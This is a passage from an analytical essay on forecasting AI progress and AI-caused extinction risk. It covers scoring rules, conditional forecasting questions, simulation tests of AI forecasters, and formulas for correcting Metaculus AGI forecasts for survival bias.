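| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they clearly aren't, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Any one result alone favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, and the right figure for all four is somewhere between that and 65 to 1.

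This is good evidence that the superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, but it is little evidence about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Their own conditional answer implies that faster progress should raise their estimate towards 1%, not 3%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. A good short-run record is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk.

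### Short-run questions that bear on the long run

Organizers can also look for events in the next few years that should change people's estimates of extinction risk. They can score forecasts of these events in the ordinary way, as long as people survive to do the scoring.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such questions. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, in interviews, which events would most change their estimates of AI extinction by 2100. Extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how they would change their extinction forecast if it happened or didn't.

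These answers determine a question's value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view. The Brier score gives a simple way to calculate it. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability q expects a penalty of q(1 − q), so a 1% extinction risk has an expected penalty of 0.0099. Suppose a warning event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecaster will raise the risk to 5.5%, and otherwise lower it to 0.5%. These average out to 1%, as they should. The expected penalty after learning the answer is

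0.1 × 0.055 × 0.945 + 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.009675

The answer is therefore worth 0.000225, or 2.3% of what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. Learning whether another event will happen is worth only 0.24% of that maximum if the event would raise the risk to 50% but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Other scoring rules give different percentages, but the best questions are still about events that are both informative and reasonably likely.

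An earlier measure, the "Evidence Ratio" that Karger and colleagues proposed in a 2022 paper, does not account for the second requirement. It divides the gap between the average forecasts under Yes and No by the amount of disagreement among forecasters. Questions that bring forecasters closer to agreement score higher, but an event with a one-in-a-million chance can score as highly as a likely one. Karger and colleagues separately advise teams to avoid events that are too improbable.

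McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more valuable than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' (p = 0.025). The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, reached 6.3% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another of their questions, which reached 3.6%, is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

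These results come from only eight people, who made difficult judgments very quickly and were fairly skeptical about AI risk. The superforecasters cared most about questions of concrete harm, while the experts in the study seemed more interested in whether developers had aligned AI systems with human goals. Even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

The scores also reward only half of the answer. In 2030 an organizer can check whether AI systems froze people's assets, but not whether that should raise the estimated risk of extinction from 1% to 5%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters then change their estimates as much as they said they would. This would test their consistency but not their accuracy. An organizer could also use reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts of the size of the change, with all the problems described above.

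Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, is meant to reward the long-run answer directly. Forecasters answer a long-run question and a related short-run one, and their reward depends partly on the short-run accuracy of others who gave the same long-run answer. Someone who expects rapid AI progress should think that others who expect it will make the most accurate short-run forecasts, and would therefore want to give the same long-run answer as them.

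Choice-matching works only if people with different long-run views also make different short-run forecasts. A commenter on the tournament announcement quotes the report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between those most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the two sides expect much the same in the next few years, choice-matching gives them little reason to be honest about extinction. Such agreement also makes good short-run questions hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people searched for such questions together. One side put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%.

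### Practice in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, an organizer can let a catastrophe happen, score the forecasts and start again. The 2022 paper by Karger and colleagues recommended this as training for people, who rarely get feedback on probabilities below 1%. In 2026 Lee and colleagues did it with 24 AI models, using a city-building game, a strategy game and a model of an epidemic.

Each model read a report on the state of a world and forecast what would happen next. Scoring forecasts against 1,000 replays is much more informative than scoring them against a single outcome. If a disaster has a 2% chance and doesn't happen, a single-outcome score favors the forecaster who said 0%, but the replays show that the one who said 2% was right.

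In the city game, every model overestimated rare events. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less. No model did better than a strategy of answering 5% every time, although the comparison is unfair because choosing that strategy requires knowing that all the events are rare.

Forecasters could also use simulations to learn the difference between conditioning on survival and removing catastrophes. The organizer would calculate the survival-conditioned probability by counting only the replays without a catastrophe, and the catastrophe-removed probability by switching catastrophes off and running the replays again. Forecasters could estimate both probabilities and receive a separate score for each.

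Lee and colleagues tested similar skills. In the strategy game, they told the models one true fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, over all the questions, they would have done about as well by ignoring the fact. In the epidemic model, the researchers asked how a vaccination campaign would change the number of infections. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

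The models' forecasts in the strategy game share at least one weakness with forecasts about the real world, which is that they set the 75th percentile too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In the game, they exceeded it 56% of the time for forecasts 150 turns ahead. In forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, they exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Forecasters who make this mistake about AI would be surprised too often by how far or how fast it advances.

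Nobody has yet tested whether training in these simulations improves real forecasts. Models' rankings in the simulations correlate strongly with their rankings on two leaderboards of real-world forecasting (0.90 and 0.86), but only weakly with those on a third (0.37). Much of the agreement may be because more capable models do better at most things.

Forecasters also can't use simulations to estimate how likely a real AI catastrophe is, because programmers choose the rules that determine how often simulated disasters happen. Simulations may help a forecaster learn to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, but evidence about AI has to come from the real world.

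## Converting a published forecast into the probability a decision needs

People who use a published forecast rarely wrote the question themselves. They have to work out which probability the number represents, then turn it into the one their decision depends on. Five steps are enough for most forecasts:

1. Find out what the question assumed. Look for a clause about catastrophes and a rule for what happens if one occurs.
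2. Find out when the question resolves. Only catastrophes before then can affect the score.
3. Estimate the chance of a catastrophe before resolution, once for futures in which the milestone arrives and once for futures in which it doesn't.
4. Convert the forecast using the formula in the next subsection.
5. Repeat the conversion with the lowest and highest risks that seem reasonable, and report the range. Include the unconverted number, because many forecasters may have reported their honest beliefs and ignored the scoring incentive.

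Some forecasts fail at step 1. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction true. By contrast, the LEAP panel's definition requires AGI to beat top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs.

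Even when the milestone is clear, readers may not know whether forecasters accounted for possible disasters. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a Metaculus question about an easier milestone than general AI. In October 2025 the factor with the most votes on its page was a Chinese war over Taiwan, so some users were thinking about wars. But the page listed the war's effect as "Earlier", although a war that closed chip factories should delay AI.

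### The conversion formula

Let r be the published probability, assumed to be survival-conditioned, and let q be the unconditional probability. Let a and b be the chances of avoiding a catastrophe before resolution with and without the milestone. The published odds are the unconditional odds multiplied by a/b, the same factor that separates a forecaster's best-scoring report from their honest belief. Multiplying by b/a converts them back:

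q/(1 − q) = r/(1 − r) × b/a

We can check this with the 100 histories of the 2035 question. Civilization survives in 48 of the 64 histories with the milestone (75%) and in 32 of the 36 without it (89%). The probability of the milestone conditional on survival is therefore 48/80, or 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.89/0.75 gives 1.78 to 1, which matches the unconditional probability of 64%.

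The next table assumes that a catastrophe can happen only if the milestone arrives, so b is 1.

| Risk before resolution if the milestone arrives | A true 50% appears as | A published 50% converts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 30% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

When both risks are small, the correction is roughly r × (1 − r) times the difference between them. A difference of 10 percentage points therefore moves a published 50% by about 2.5 points and a published 90% by about 0.9 points. If catastrophe is more likely without the milestone, because wars interrupt the research, the correction lowers the forecast.

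A forecast that assumes catastrophes cannot happen needs a different calculation. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, assuming that science continues undisturbed. If permanent interruptions have an independent hazard of 0.2% a year, and the milestone's own hazard is constant, the unconditional probability of reaching it by 2047 is about 49%.

### Metaculus in late 2026

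In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Their median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. By early December the median for general AI had moved to 15 April 2030, but the earlier figures show the size of the correction just as well.

These forecasters also gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Suppose a reader accepts that number and, to be cautious, assumes that any extinction would come before Metaculus could resolve the question about general AI. The chance of general AI by November 2030 then rises from 50% to 50.3%, and the median moves about two weeks earlier, so the reader can ignore the correction.

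Even this correction is too large, because the table assumes that futures without AI by the deadline are safe. Metaculus forecasters predict a date, and the question can stay open until 2199. Someone who expects AI in 2035 instead of 2029 still expects it to arrive, and it may be just as dangerous then. If the risk is the same whenever AI arrives, a equals b and the median needs no correction, whether that risk is 1% or 50%.

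The correction becomes important for people who think an early arrival would be especially dangerous and any catastrophe would be very fast. Suppose general AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone before the question resolves if it arrives by November 2030, and a 10% chance if it arrives later, when safety research has advanced. The published 50% then becomes 56%, and the median moves about seven months earlier. If the risks are instead 50% and zero, the published forecast becomes 67% and the median moves to about the middle of 2029.

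The correction matters only if the catastrophe comes before anyone can test the system and record the result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but even a takeover that soon could come after the result is recorded.

That seems unlikely for weakly general AI. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI to follow it by 28 months, and they give a 25% chance of a gap shorter than about eight and a half months. If Metaculus took eight and a half months to resolve the question, and superintelligence had a 50% chance of immediately killing everyone, the risk before resolution would be about 12.5%, which would raise a published 50% to 53%. The correction would be much smaller if Metaculus resolved the question within weeks.

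### Why the 1% cannot settle the matter

Metaculus' 1%, which a reader might use to correct its AGI forecast, has the same problem, because forecasters would not be scored on that question either if humanity went extinct.

The mean forecasts are much higher than the medians. In October 2024, when 70 people had answered will_aldred's question about extinction five years after AGI, the median was 1% and the mean was 13.2%. The upper half of the forecasts must therefore have averaged at least 25%. The gap was wider in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, where the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. A few forecasters may have entered extreme numbers carelessly, but forecasters disagreed widely on both questions, which the 1% medians don't show.

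The 1% also leaves out catastrophes that people survive. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of fewer than 5 billion people, roughly 40% below today's population. A disaster on that scale could easily close a forecasting platform. The question belongs to the series that assumes AGI doesn't cause extinction, so a reader could add the 3% and the 1% for a total risk of about 4%. That would convert a published 50% to 51%.

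Using the mean of 13.2% instead would convert the forecast to 53.5%. Even if the 1% is too low by a factor of 13, the error has little effect on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It would matter greatly to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

### Comparison with ordinary error

Forecasts of general AI have moved much further for other reasons. Metaculus' median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, recorded a median of September 2032 in March 2026, and Metaculus showed February 2033 in June. The median is now back close to its February 2025 date. Forecasts of weakly general AI have also moved a lot. In December 2024, Metaculus' median for it was 11 December 2026, which is now only days away.

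| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | |

In June 2026 the forecasters gave general AI roughly a 35% chance of arriving by November 2030, based on linear interpolation between their published lower quartile and median. Within months they raised this to 50%. A survival correction would turn 35% into 50% only if the risk of catastrophe before resolution were 45% when the milestone is reached and zero when it isn't.

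Forecasters have also made large errors on questions that have since been answered. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bullish by the LEAP panel's standards, but he still expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

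The largest miss was also in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. A survival correction could raise that 7% to 50% only if solving the problem had a 92% risk of causing a catastrophe before anyone could record the solution.

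Errors of this kind are not all in the same direction. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and the median forecast for weakly general AI has moved later since 2024. Past underestimates therefore don't justify moving every AI forecast earlier by a fixed amount.

People who study the question full time also disagree about the latest evidence. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies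 that this evidence concerns automating AI research and does not show that the resulting systems would soon beat top experts at everything else.

Lifland and colleagues' own estimates of the chance that such a system arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Correcting for survival could move a forecast from one end of that range to the other only if the risk of catastrophe were about 71%. Most readers will therefore improve a forecast of general AI more by studying recent progress than by refining the correction for catastrophe. The exceptions are people who expect a fast catastrophe and anyone using the forecast to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

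### Checking forecasts against one another

Readers can sometimes find errors by comparing answers to related questions. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and superintelligence 33 months later, in about July 2030. But their median for general AI, which should be easier to build than superintelligence, was June 2033. Three years is a large gap, even though medians don't add exactly and only 332 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. By the second half of 2026, the gap had shrunk to ten months.

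The forecasts of extinction had a similar problem. In late 2025, the forecast on jzima's question was a 1% chance of human extinction before 2100 from any cause. At about the same time, the forecast on will_aldred's question was a 2% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. If AGI has a 95% chance of arriving before 2095, the second forecast implies at least a 1.9% chance of extinction before 2100, so the two can't both be right. Rounding might explain the conflict, since 1.4% and 1.5% would be consistent. The five-year figure has since fallen to 1%, so the forecasts no longer conflict, though either could still be wrong.

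A longer chain of questions allows a stricter test:

- Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a fall of that size within any five years. The forecast was 35% in 2025.
- On Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of questions about global catastrophes, forecasters gave a 25% chance in June 2026 that such a catastrophe would be due to AI.
- They also gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people.

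Multiplying the three gives a 2.6% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity before 2100, leaving about 400 million people. Forecasters on another Metaculus question put the chance of extinction within 20 years of such a population loss at 22%. Together, these forecasts imply about a 0.6% chance that AI causes extinction, which is consistent with the 1% for all causes.

It fits less well with lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), where the forecast in October 2025 was 2%. If the chance of losing 95% of humanity is 2.6%, about three-quarters of those disasters would have to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Yet only 22% of them are supposed to end in extinction. Both figures could be right if AI catastrophes are much deadlier than others, or if most of these tiny populations survive for 20 years. It seems more likely that different people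 answered the questions without comparing them.

The chain's result also shifts as forecasts change. On Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the forecast chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% of people was 45% in December 2024, 22% in August 2025 and 30% in June 2026. Using 22% lowers the 2.6% result to 1.9%, and using 45% raises it to 3.9%. Even if the forecasts were consistent with each other, they could all be too low, because a disaster that killed nearly everyone would probably prevent any of these questions from being scored.

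### Multiplying a milestone by its risk

To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, analysts often multiply the probability of the milestone by the risk of catastrophe if it is reached. This works only if the milestone probability is unconditional. In the earlier example, the milestone has a 40% chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% with it and 1% without it. A platform would tend to publish 32%, the milestone's probability conditional on survival.

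The right calculation is 40% × 30%, or 12%. Using the published 32% instead of 40% gives 9.6%, which is too low by a fifth, because the 30% is a share of all arrivals, including the fatal ones, while the 32% already excludes the fatal ones.

The error grows with the risk. If the milestone had a 90% risk of catastrophe, the survival-conditioned probability would be 6.3%, and multiplying it by 90% would give 5.7% instead of the correct 36%. Anyone worried about a severe risk should therefore convert the milestone forecast to an unconditional probability before multiplying it by the risk. In the 30% case, multiplying the odds of 32 to 68 by 0.99/0.70 recovers the unconditional 40%.

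The two numbers must also cover the same period. Multiplying a 50% chance of AGI by November 2030 and a 1% risk of extinction over the following five years gives 0.5%. That figure includes the chance of extinction as late as 2035, so it is not the chance of extinction by 2030.

### Which probability for which decision

The right probability also depends on which event the decision-maker is waiting for. Mowshowitz lists several events that people conflate when they talk about AI timelines, including the arrival of a particular capability, effects on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

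| Decision | Probability to use | Event to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When safety work must be ready | Unconditional, including fatal arrivals | The point of no return |
| How to divide an investment | Survival-conditioned, counting only futures where money still matters | Effects on company profits |
| How much to save for a pension | Survival-conditioned, plus the chance of surviving | Effects on jobs and prices |
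| When a law must be in force | Unconditional, with and without the law | AI taking over AI research |

Safety planners need the early part of the forecast more than its median. On Metaculus' figures from the second half of 2026, safety work finished in November 2030 would have a 50% chance of being too late, and work finished in March 2028 would have a 25% chance. Mowshowitz adds that a plan that works only if AI moves very fast is also bad.

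Investors can mostly ignore futures in which nobody can use the money. In the 40% example, someone choosing between AI shares and other assets should give the milestone a weight of 32%, because a catastrophe makes both choices worthless. But someone deciding whether to save at all must also consider the 12.6% chance of a catastrophe, in which the savings would be wasted.

Pension planners can use some of Metaculus' forecasts without converting them, because the questions already exclude extinction. For five years after AGI, the median forecasts are 7.4% annual growth in the world economy and a 40% employment-to-population ratio in the United States. Only 35 and 28 people answered these questions, respectively, so the forecasts are a starting point at best.

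Regulators face an extra difficulty because a law can change both the date of the milestone and its danger. Suppose a law leaves the chance of the milestone at 40% but cuts the risk that the milestone causes a catastrophe from 30% to 15%. The overall chance of a catastrophe caused by the milestone falls from 12% to 6%, but the survival-conditioned probability of the milestone rises from 32% to 36%, because people survive in more of the futures where it is reached. A regulator who looked only at the survival-conditioned forecast might wrongly conclude that the law had sped AI up.
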